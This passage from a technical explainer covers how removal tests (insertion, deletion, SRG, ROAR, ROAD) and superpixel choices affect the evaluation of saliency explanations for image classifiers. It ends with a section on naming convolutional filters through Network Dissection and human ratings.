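| Most influential first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The SRG is 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28. A random ranking gets zero on average, since neither order has an advantage.

### The tests hide pixels too

All three tests have to fill the removed pixels with something, so they are exposed to the same bias as the explanations. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so their insertion test starts from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But the filling can fool the classifier as well as the loss of evidence can, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

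Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar filling. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs got 0.5% of these pictures right, compared with 76.68% of intact ones. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way got 63.53% right. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the useful information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar filling.

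A bad explanation can pass a deletion test if the model isn't retrained. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in reverse order of importance. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features without retraining, but when they retrained the model, accuracy stayed flat until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

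The choice of filling can also change which explanation method ranks highest. When Blücher and colleagues removed the most influential regions first, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods with pieces of random training images as the filling, but last when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, did the filling. Across 40 combinations of filling, superpixel count and network, removing the most influential regions first gave 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least influential first gave 23.

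SRG reduced this to seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. It is more stable because a filling that makes the network fail early shrinks both areas, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of this shared effect. But if a hole happens to look like a balloon, it distorts one removal order more than the other, and subtraction leaves that error in the result. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) used SRG to compare over 300 explanation pipelines in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, and they claim only that it eliminates some of the effects of unfamiliar pictures.

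An explanation also has an advantage if it is computed with the same filling as the test. In a test by Blücher and colleagues that used a simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when computed with that algorithm and 0.40 when computed with mean colour. The best method of any other kind reached 0.35, so the shared filling doesn't fully explain why Shapley values did better.

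Researchers still use these tests widely. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports insertion and deletion scores but notes that such metrics create inputs the model has never seen. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) directly optimises the area between the two curves. A high score is then partly a result of the method's design, and is weak evidence of faithfulness unless it holds up when the hidden pixels are filled in other ways. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, finds that results also depend on the size of the removed pieces and on whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. A researcher can therefore choose settings that make a favoured method win, as *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates on several datasets with seemingly innocent changes.

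*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows the restored pixels are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the network used the same internal computation as on the intact photograph.

### What the outline gives away

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new networks can learn to ignore the filling, but they can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted.

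Suppose a network has to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, and the test removes it and retrains the network. The hole shows where the object was, so the retrained network can still answer perfectly. The good explanation then fails the test because accuracy doesn't fall.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues give this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They then measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network only on black-and-white maps of which pixels an explanation would remove. With maps from one version of integrated gradients, the network named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

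They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

```
I(picture; class) = I(picture; class | outline)
                  + I(outline; class)
                  − I(outline; class | picture)
```

Here "picture" means the photograph after filling, and "outline" means the pattern of removed pixels. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is supposed to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is what the outline reveals about the class, and the third is what the outline would add once the picture is known. If the filling is a fixed colour, the outline is visible in the picture, so the third term is zero and everything the outline reveals about the class counts in the result.

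The outlines of removed pixels can greatly affect how an explanation method ranks. When Rong and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, the version of integrated gradients with the revealing outlines ranked last of four versions if the pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, but first if the filling concealed the outline.

Superpixels are especially prone to this problem because their borders tend to follow the edges of objects, so hiding all the superpixels of a bird can leave a bird-shaped hole. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) therefore uses a fixed grid of square patches in its test instead of segments that depend on the image.

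### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Train new networks for each explanation (ROAR) | Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and repeated each training five times; the outline can leak |
| Fill holes with a noisy blend of nearby pixels (ROAD) | About 33 seconds per explanation method on CIFAR-10, against 3,903 for ROAR; some inconsistency remains |
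| Black out half of the patches during training | About 20 hours on four GPUs for a ResNet-50 |
| Fine-tune on images with one missing patch | About 7 hours for a ResNet-50; tests only single patches |
| Drop tokens | Works only for transformers |
| Inpaint with a diffusion model | Slow; may redraw the missing object |
| Correct the network's outputs | Leaves the network's internal response to the filling unchanged |

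Rong and colleagues developed ROAD (RemOve And Debias) to conceal the outline. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Some neighbours may also be missing, so the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

After retraining, the rankings from the two removal orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. ROAD also made retraining mostly unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on ImageNet for this reason. However, a blend of nearby pixels is harder to spot when the holes are small and scattered, and a large superpixel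 would probably still become a noticeably smooth patch.

Training with occlusion includes the filling in the network's training data. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its LIME explanations became clearly better than random ones in the removal test. This is a good solution for someone who has yet to train a classifier. If a network is already in use, however, the explanations describe its retrained replacement, which may rely on different evidence.

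Hesse and colleagues make a smaller change. They fine-tune the network on ordinary training images, half of which have one patch missing. The patch is chosen at random, so its outline reveals nothing about the class. They then delete each patch in turn and check whether the explanation ranks the patches in the same order as the resulting drops in the class score. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images barely changed, from 76.12% to 76.92%. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, its accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. But deleting one patch at a time can't detect duplicate evidence, such as either wheel of the bicycle in the earlier example.

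Diffusion inpainting produces the most natural pictures. When Blücher and colleagues hid random superpixels, filling them in this way best preserved the probability of the original class. It also affected a transformer much as dropping tokens did. The probability may stay high because the network can classify the image from what remains, or because the diffusion model has redrawn the hidden part, such as a wheel.

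With synthetic images, researchers can remove an object part without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of artificial birds for this purpose. This separates the effect of losing a part from the effect of a hole, but only for networks trained on artificial birds.

Of the recent proposals, MCal, by Sridhar and colleagues, requires the least computation. It leaves the network unchanged and passes its class scores, z, through a linear formula, Wz + b. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction on an occluded image matches the network's original prediction on the intact one. This takes six parameters for a two-class network but about a million for an ImageNet network, so Sridhar and colleagues suggest a simpler version for large numbers of classes. On medical images, text and tables, MCal was competitive with retraining and sometimes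 better.

MCal's success suggests that much of the bias is a simple tilt towards certain classes. But MCal is fitted to keep the original prediction even on scans where the filling covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP explanations improved on brain scans, measured by how well the top-ranked regions alone preserve the prediction. Because this measure also uses occluded scans, on which MCal is trained to preserve predictions, some improvement was to be expected whether or not the explanations became more faithful.

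## How the choice of superpixels changes the explanation

LIME's scores can't show that a network relies on something smaller than a superpixel. The superpixel borders depend on the segmentation software, and many users keep the default. Two segmentations of the same photograph can point to different evidence, even when the network and the filling used for hidden superpixels stay the same.

### How the algorithms cut up an image

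SLIC starts with k cluster centres on a regular grid, as Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) explain in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. In an image of N pixels, the centres are S = √(N/k) pixels apart, so 49 centres on a 224×224 image are 32 pixels apart. SLIC first nudges each centre away from any edge, to the pixel in its 3×3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least. It then compares each pixel with the nearby centres using this distance:

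```
D = √( (colour difference)² + m² × (distance in pixels / S)² )
```

Suppose a pixel is 16 pixels from centre A and 24 from centre B, and its colour differs from A's by 20 and from B's by 5. With m = 10, D is 20.6 for A and 9.0 for B, so the pixel joins B. With m = 40, D is 28.3 for A and 30.4 for B, so it joins A. A small m produces superpixels that follow colour edges closely, while a large m produces compact, almost square ones. SLIC then recomputes the centres, repeats these steps, and finally attaches any stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

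Quickshift, LIME's default method, groups pixels without using cluster centres. It estimates how crowded the area around each pixel is by counting pixels that are close in both colour and position. It then links every pixel to the nearest pixel in a more crowded area and cuts links longer than a set limit. Pixels that remain linked form a superpixel. Felzenszwalb's method starts with every pixel as its own segment and compares neighbouring pixels, beginning with the most similar pairs. It merges two segments if the difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them. Users can't directly set the number or size of superpixels in either method, and Felzenszwalb's superpixels tend to vary widely in size and shape.

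Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, is itself a neural network. It learned to outline objects from examples that people had drawn or corrected, and later from its own outlines. It can therefore keep a striped shirt in one piece where a colour-based method would cut along the stripes. But Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026) note in *SUPERVISE* that such models favour certain scales and categories of object, while superpixels can also capture small regions with no obvious name.

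None of these methods uses the network, so the borders follow colour or, with Segment Anything, the kinds of object that people outline. If a network relies on half a wheel and a strip of road, probably no region will match.

The standard tests of superpixels don't involve a classifier either. Walther and colleagues compared 31 methods on seven datasets, using 20 measures of properties such as fit to object outlines, regularity of shape and uniformity of colour. These goals conflict, as a plain grid came first for regularity on all seven datasets but last or second to last for fitting objects. Requesting the same number of superpixels doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since two methods set to produce 350 returned 356 and 427. Walther and colleagues leave open how any of these measures relates to performance in later uses, which would include explanation.

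### Agreement with people, and with a known answer

In an early comparison, Schallner and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in microscope images of blood cells. They chose 100 images of infected cells, each with a single visible sign of infection. For the 85 images that the network classified correctly, they used the Jaccard index to compare LIME's top superpixel with an area marked by hand as the most relevant.

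| Method | Mean overlap with the marked area | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Compact Watershed treats colour changes as hills and floods the image from chosen starting points, with a penalty that keeps the pieces compact. Its overlap score is surprisingly high for a single superpixel compared with a hand-marked area. Schallner and colleagues had tuned every method except the default Quickshift to maximise this overlap. Tuning Quickshift raised its score by 0.37, three times the gap between the best and worst tuned methods, so the settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

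The overlap measures only how plausible the explanations are, since nobody knew what the network relied on. Schallner and colleagues also doubt that the ranking would hold for other kinds of images, because small, even superpixels suit a parasite better than they suit a large, irregular object.

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what the network uses, and training it on artificial data doesn't guarantee that they will. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy without using the objects in the centre, so they built a network and set every weight by hand.

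Their network counts pixels of certain exact colours and names the commonest. Its images show patches of several colours on a uniform background. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it uses only sums and ReLUs:

```
above(i, x)  = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )
equals(N, x) = ReLU( above(N − 1, x) − above(N, x) )
match        = ReLU( equals(R, r) + equals(G, g) + equals(B, b) − 2 )
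```

For whole numbers, the first line gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The second line therefore gives 1 only if x equals N, and the third gives 1 only if the pixel's values r, g and b all match. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, so every patch pixel matters, and to the same degree.

Zhang and colleagues scored explanations by F1, which combines precision (the share of the map's total importance that falls on pixels the network uses) and recall (how fully the map covers those pixels). LIME with Felzenszwalb's superpixels scored below 0.5, which they counted as a failure. With Quickshift, it passed at a threshold of 0.5 but failed at 0.6, and with Segment Anything it passed at both.

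The network and the scoring method were the same each time. The results differ because LIME colours a whole superpixel according to one score. If a superpixel contains 100 patch pixels and 100 background pixels, half of the highlighted area is background that the network ignores, so the superpixel's precision is 0.5 even if LIME has measured the effect of hiding it perfectly.

This is a favourable case for Segment Anything, because the evidence is a set of visible patches with clean borders. We can't infer from its success here how it would do with a network that relies on a tint or on part of an object. Passing also shows only that an explanation has not failed on this network.

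The same experiment is a reason to be careful with studies that lack a known answer. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might react to filling. They ranked explanation methods by insertion and deletion tests and compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without the unpredictable reaction, the correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61, still far from 1.

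### Segmentation against the other settings

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually present the segmentation, sampling and scoring formula as one package. Pihlgren and Främling separated these parts and recombined them. They tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took close to a billion runs of the networks. They divided each image into either a 7×7 grid of squares or SLIC superpixels grown from 49 centres.

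The table gives the Symmetric Relevance Gain in percent, averaged over networks and sampling methods. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) scores a region by taking the network's output on the intact photograph and subtracting its average output with that region hidden. In the smoothed maps, each pixel's value is an average of the nearby regions' scores, weighted by how much hiding each region dimmed that pixel.

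| Formula | Grid | SLIC | Grid, smoothed | SLIC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| SHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Switching from the grid to SLIC added between 2.2 and 2.9 points, while switching formulas within a column changed the result by at most 1.3. So when a paper reports a better formula, the improvement may come from better superpixels. However, smoothing the grid's scores recovered more than half of SLIC's advantage, which suggests that much of the grid's problem was its hard, badly placed borders.

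Sampling mattered far more than either. With LIME's formula and random occlusion patterns, the average gain was 6.8 with 50 patterns, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with several thousand. Kernel SHAP's default sampling, which mostly uses patterns that hide very few or nearly all of the regions, gave only 18.2 even with several thousand. When computing time is fixed, it is probably better to improve the sampling before the superpixels. The experiment compared only two segmentations, each with about 49 regions, so it can't show how much the number of regions matters.

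Other evidence also suggests that following visible edges helps. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed the gradient for every pixel and averaged it within groups. On 200 ImageNet photographs, plain gradients had an insertion score of 54.2%. Averaging over superpixels raised this to 62.9%, while the same number of square groups gave 58.0% and random groups gave 42.9%. On the deletion test, superpixels did about as well as single pixels, and squares did clearly worse. The choice of superpixel algorithm made little visible difference to the maps.

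Gong and colleagues consider it an advantage that the software draws superpixels without using the network. Random errors in the gradient should have little to do with where the borders fall, so averaging within a superpixel cancels many of them. Maps from two separately trained networks then look more alike, which helps a doctor who wants to learn which parts of an eye photograph indicate anaemia. The averaging could be a drawback for someone debugging one network, because it may also remove real differences between networks. Gong and colleagues accept that instability is less of a problem in that case.

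They also recommend 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per image and found that very large superpixels made the maps less stable and less faithful. LIME would need many more masking patterns to score that many superpixels, whereas averaging a gradient over them takes almost no extra computation.

### A printed code that SLIC missed

Superpixel explanations can go wrong when the important evidence is small, as it can be in scanned documents. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) uses RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 classes, such as letters, invoices and emails. Many of the scans carry a printed identification code that gives away the class. The paper cites Saifullah and colleagues, who found that networks' reliance on these codes affects 25% to 50% of predictions. Larson and colleagues later found that accuracy drops substantially when the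 codes are obscured.

Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 of the scans. They then ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. They filled hidden regions with black and tried between 100 and 8,000 occlusion patterns per page.

Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried regions designed for documents. One version used only the boxes that text-recognition software drew around each piece of text. Another divided the page into a 4×4 grid. The rest kept each text box whole and divided the remaining page into grid cells.

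| Regions | Agreement between runs | Quality of linear fit (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
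| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Agreement is the average Spearman correlation between the region rankings from repeated runs. R² is the share of the variation in the network's output that LIME's linear formula reproduces. With SLIC, the formula reproduced just over one-fifth of that variation.

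Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should match the structure of the document. The text boxes support this, since they did best on both insertion and deletion. But the 4×4 grid, which ignores that structure, gave the most stable explanations because it has only 16 scores to estimate. Adding finer grids to the text boxes steadily reduced stability, until it fell below SLIC's. The number of regions therefore seems to explain much of the difference in stability. Telnoff and colleagues also found that pages with more regions needed more patterns before the rankings settled.

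Fitting superpixels to the text doesn't guarantee good scores either. Text boxes with a single background region did worse than SLIC on both insertion and deletion. Hiding that region blackens all the paper between the boxes, which probably makes the page unrecognisable. When the text boxes are the only regions, LIME never hides the background, which may partly explain their success.

The clearest evidence comes from 60 pages on which Telnoff and colleagues checked by hand where each explanation ranked the identification code. The text-box explanation ranked the code first on 15 pages. The SLIC explanation ranked it among the top five superpixels on only five of those 15. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and on one page it was 71. Someone who saw only the five superpixels that LIME normally highlights would have had no reason to suspect the code on those ten pages.

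Telnoff and colleagues' explanation is that SLIC merges the small code with the paper around it. This can only be part of the explanation, because hiding a superpixel that contains the whole code still hides the code, and the score should reflect that. Merging makes the result harder to read, since the highlight covers more than the code. The score is more likely to shrink when SLIC splits the code between superpixels, for the same reason that it shrinks for a shape spread over several pieces. Blackening the blank paper around the code may also change the output and obscure the effect of hiding the code. With so many superpixels and such a poor linear fit, some of the low ranks may just be noise.

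The count is also biased, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages on which the text boxes had succeeded. They don't report how often SLIC ranked a code highly when the text boxes did not. They also infer from the text-box rankings and the earlier studies that this ResNet-50 relied on the codes. Covering only the codes and measuring the change in the network's predictions would be a more direct test. Still, the earlier studies make the codes a likely shortcut, and an average rank of 39 is far outside the top five.

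The text boxes revealed this shortcut because the shortcut was text. If it had been a scanner smudge in the margin, no box would have contained it, so LIME with text boxes alone could not have scored it.

### Attempts at better regions

One solution is to let people choose the regions. In *LIMEcraft* by Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), the user outlines an object or uploads an outline, and the software divides the areas inside and outside it into superpixels separately. No superpixel can then cross the outline, which helps with objects that blend into their surroundings or are partly hidden.

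Drawing superpixels by hand mainly makes an explanation easier to read. In a survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft's average ratings were higher than LIME's on every question, and some of the largest differences were in how well the borders were chosen. These ratings are opinions about the tool, and nobody tested whether its users understood the network better. Hryniewska and colleagues also added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and found that LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's when the noise was strong. This is partly a result of how the comparison was set up, because the hand-drawn outline stayed in place while the automatic borders moved.

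Drawing regions can improve faithfulness if the user already suspects something. An auditor who had heard about the identification codes could outline one and measure its effect. But Hryniewska and colleagues warn that people will not mark what they have not noticed, such as a lesion, and people often overlook shortcuts.

LIMEcraft's editing tools may be more useful for finding out what a network relies on. They can recolour, enlarge, move, rotate or remove the outlined area. A skin-lesion classifier gave the correct class a probability of 54.79% for a photograph of a mole. Recolouring changed its prediction to benign keratosis, with a probability of 99.80%. Removing hairs from the original picture lowered the probability of the correct class to 33.54% and made melanoma the most likely label. A heat map could have highlighted the lesion in all three pictures without showing how much colour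 mattered. However, the edited pictures may be unfamiliar to the network, and this classifier was only 64.6% accurate.

A model such as Segment Anything can produce object segments without anyone drawing them by hand. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt combine LIME with such models and arrange the segments in a hierarchy. A reader can easily name a segment that covers a whole dog. AttributionLab suggests that such segments can also improve faithfulness when the network's evidence covers whole objects. Smaller segments would help if the network uses only the dog's ears, because a highlight over the whole dog is then too large and may lead the reader to conclude that the network recognises the entire animal.

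A third approach takes the borders from the network itself. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, enlarge the activation maps of several layers to the size of the image, so that every pixel has a long list of activations. They scale the lists to stop the layers with the most maps from dominating, then cluster pixels whose lists are similar. They call the results Neuro-Activated Superpixels. (ACE, a method for finding concepts, also groups pieces of images by their activations, but cuts the pieces out with ordinary superpixels first.)

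Activation-based regions that look odd can be informative about the network. One photograph shows a person next to a car, and the network's ten classes include cars but not people. SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method outlined parts of the person. The activation-based regions grouped her with the wheels, which suggests that the network did not treat her as a separate thing. However, she got her own region when Boubekki and colleagues used more clusters or different layers. The borders also vary between runs because the clustering starts at random.

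Clustering the activations for all the bird photographs together produced one cluster that contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, along with a watermark. This suggests that the network may be using the watermark as a shortcut, though later layers could ignore the whole cluster.

Activation-based regions show no clear advantage over SLIC in tests of faithfulness. Boubekki and colleagues averaged existing heat maps over each kind of region and hid the least relevant regions first. A higher score means the network kept its prediction for longer. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network to the pixels, the score was 25.1 for single pixels, 69.3 for SLIC and 61.3 for the activation-based regions. With integrated gradients, the scores were 47.7, 42.1 and 46.9, in the same order.

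The test is also questionable. Boubekki and colleagues searched for the order of hiding parts of the image that would give the highest score. For one photograph, this order removed the bird first, but the network still recognised the bird from the shape of the hole.

The new regions usually located objects more precisely. With a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM++, which combines activation maps using gradients, located 9.9% of birds with at least 70% overlap. Averaging over activation-based regions raised this to 31.0%, while averaging over SLIC superpixels raised it only to 11.0%. Maps that fit the bird more tightly are easier to read, but the improvement doesn't show that the network relies on the bird.

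The most radical option is to train a classifier that receives only the selected regions, as Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025) do in *From Pixels to Perception*. One network, the selector, takes the whole photograph as input and selects which of about 100 SLIC superpixels to keep. The method blackens the rest, and a second network, a small vision transformer, classifies what remains. The selector starts with a few regions and adds more until the classifier's confidence reaches a chosen level.

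On photographs from ten everyday classes, the system was 89.5% accurate using about 42% of the pixels, and an ordinary classifier using all of them was 89.4% accurate. On the full ImageNet test, the system was less accurate than the ordinary classifier, at 68.7% against 71.2%. Replacing SLIC with a watershed method changed the results on two datasets by less than two percentage points.

Selecting whole regions matters because a classifier can recognize an image from scattered pixels. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt kept an evenly spaced 40% of single pixels, a classifier still reached 86.8% accuracy on the ten classes. Those pixels still show most of the picture, so the selection explains nothing. Dimming the unimportant parts doesn't work either, because the network can still use the dimmed pixels even though they look unimportant to a person. COMET, an earlier method that dims them, was 88.4%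 accurate, and it was still 88.0% accurate when Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its selection to highlight the parts it had ranked lowest.

Blackening the unselected regions makes the explanation more faithful, since the classifier can't use pixels it never receives. It also makes the explanation easier to read, because a person can see exactly the same regions. Showing less of the image improves readability further but lowers accuracy. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, lowering the required confidence from 99% to 80% cut the visible area from 30% to 15% and raised the share of it on the labelled object from 69% to 78%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 87.1%.

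However, the selector can leak the label to the classifier, a problem similar to the leak in ROAR. Because the selector receives the whole photograph, it could keep pieces on the left for cats and pieces on the right for dogs, and the classifier could learn the label from their position alone. Insertion and deletion tests would not necessarily detect this. The method also explains only classifiers trained in this way, so a company can't use it to find out what its existing ResNet-50 relies on.

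## What a filter detects and whether the network needs it

An explanation can use filters instead of superpixels, but saying that an answer depends on filter 150 is useless unless the reader knows what filter 150 responds to. Researchers therefore give filters names, such as "aeroplane". The name may fit badly, and even if it fits well, the network may give the same answers without that filter.

### From activation maps to a label

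*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names filters automatically by comparing every filter in a network with Broden, a collection of labelled images built for the paper from five existing datasets. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to single pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

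The procedure for one filter has six steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the filter's activation maps.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the numbers in these maps exceed, and use it as the filter's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, blending smoothly between neighbouring values.
4. Mark the pixels above the threshold. These form the activation region.
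5. Compare the activation regions with the labelled area of every concept.
6. Name the filter after the concept that matches best, provided that the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU). This is the Jaccard index again, applied to pixels and totalled over all the images:

```
IoU =  pixels in both the activation region and the concept
       ------------------------------------------------------
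       pixels in at least one of them
```

Suppose there are only three images, and the concept is "lamp".

| Image | Activation region | Lamp | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Office | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Sunset | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 150 | 40 | 200 |

The IoU is 40/200 = 0.20. Missing the office lamp and responding to the sunset both lower it. If no other concept scores above 0.20, the filter counts as a lamp detector.

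### How weak an accepted match can be

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is very low. If a filter's activation regions and the concept cover equal areas, an overlap of only 7.7% of each area is enough to reach it. The other 92% of the activation area can lie on something else, and the filter can miss 92% of the concept.

A filter's name can still be useful when its IoU is low. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. They used the filter's strongest response in each picture to separate ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from its other classes, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A filter that responds only to the tail of a plane would overlap little with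 the whole plane but still be a good sign that one is present.

The threshold partly explains the low scores, because it is set so that a filter's activation regions cover about 0.5% of the total area. If brown covers 10% of the total area, the IoU for "brown" can't exceed 0.05, even if every pixel in the activation regions is brown. With a looser threshold that lets in 4% of the area, the IoU could reach 0.40.

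When Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, more filters were labelled as colours and textures at the looser settings. One filter that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses were both relabelled as detectors of brown. The researchers prefer a tight threshold because it picks out what is specific to each filter. But later layers receive the whole activation map, including the weaker responses, so a label based on the top 0.5% leaves out much of what the filter passes on.

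A filter's name also depends on which concepts are on the list. Zhou and colleagues point out that Broden has no entry for "the corner of a room", and that a filter for the legs of wooden stools would get a low score for "chair". In AlexNet's fourth layer, people named one filter "windows", while the software labelled it with the texture "chequered". Both names may describe the same highlighted patches, but a filter for chequered textures should respond to a chessboard, while a filter for windows should not.

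Extending the list of concepts used to require outlining more objects by hand. The 2020 version of the method uses a segmentation network instead, with 1,825 concepts and a threshold of 1%. This takes less manual work, but the segmentation network makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the fixed list. In one comparison, its labels reached an IoU of 0.184, against 0.192 for labels based on human annotations, so the need for hand-drawn outlines no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

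### Do people accept the names?

Bau and colleagues checked the names that Network Dissection gave to filters in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In earlier work, people had written a short description of each filter after seeing the image patches that activated it most. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw 15 images with the filter's activation regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. A filter counted as interpretable if the raters accepted the human description. For those filters, the raters also judged the Network Dissection name, and a second group judged the human descriptions again.

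| AlexNet layer | Interpretable filters | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns leave out the filters that people couldn't describe, so the 71% for layer 5 is a share of 194 filters. That is about 138 filters, or 54% of the whole layer. Raters accepted object names in that layer more often than texture names (75% versus 39%).

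A more basic weakness of the test is that raters see only the images where the filter responds most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter might respond only to the pets.

| Proposed name | Share of activating images that fit the name | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
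| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the activating images will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because the rater never sees that an image of a bear doesn't activate the filter. The IoU does distinguish the two names. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels, or by adding as many wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. IoU was one of five measures that passed both tests. For the measure that corresponds to rating only the top images, the score did not fall when wrong labels were added.

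In the follow-up *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge images from the whole range of a unit's activity. Judging every image would have cost about $600 per name, so they chose the 90 most informative images for each, which cut the cost to $0.72. They tested five newer naming methods on 100 filters of a ResNet-50 and 100 neurons (single-number units) of a vision transformer. For each name, they computed the correlation between the unit's activity and the presence of the named concept.

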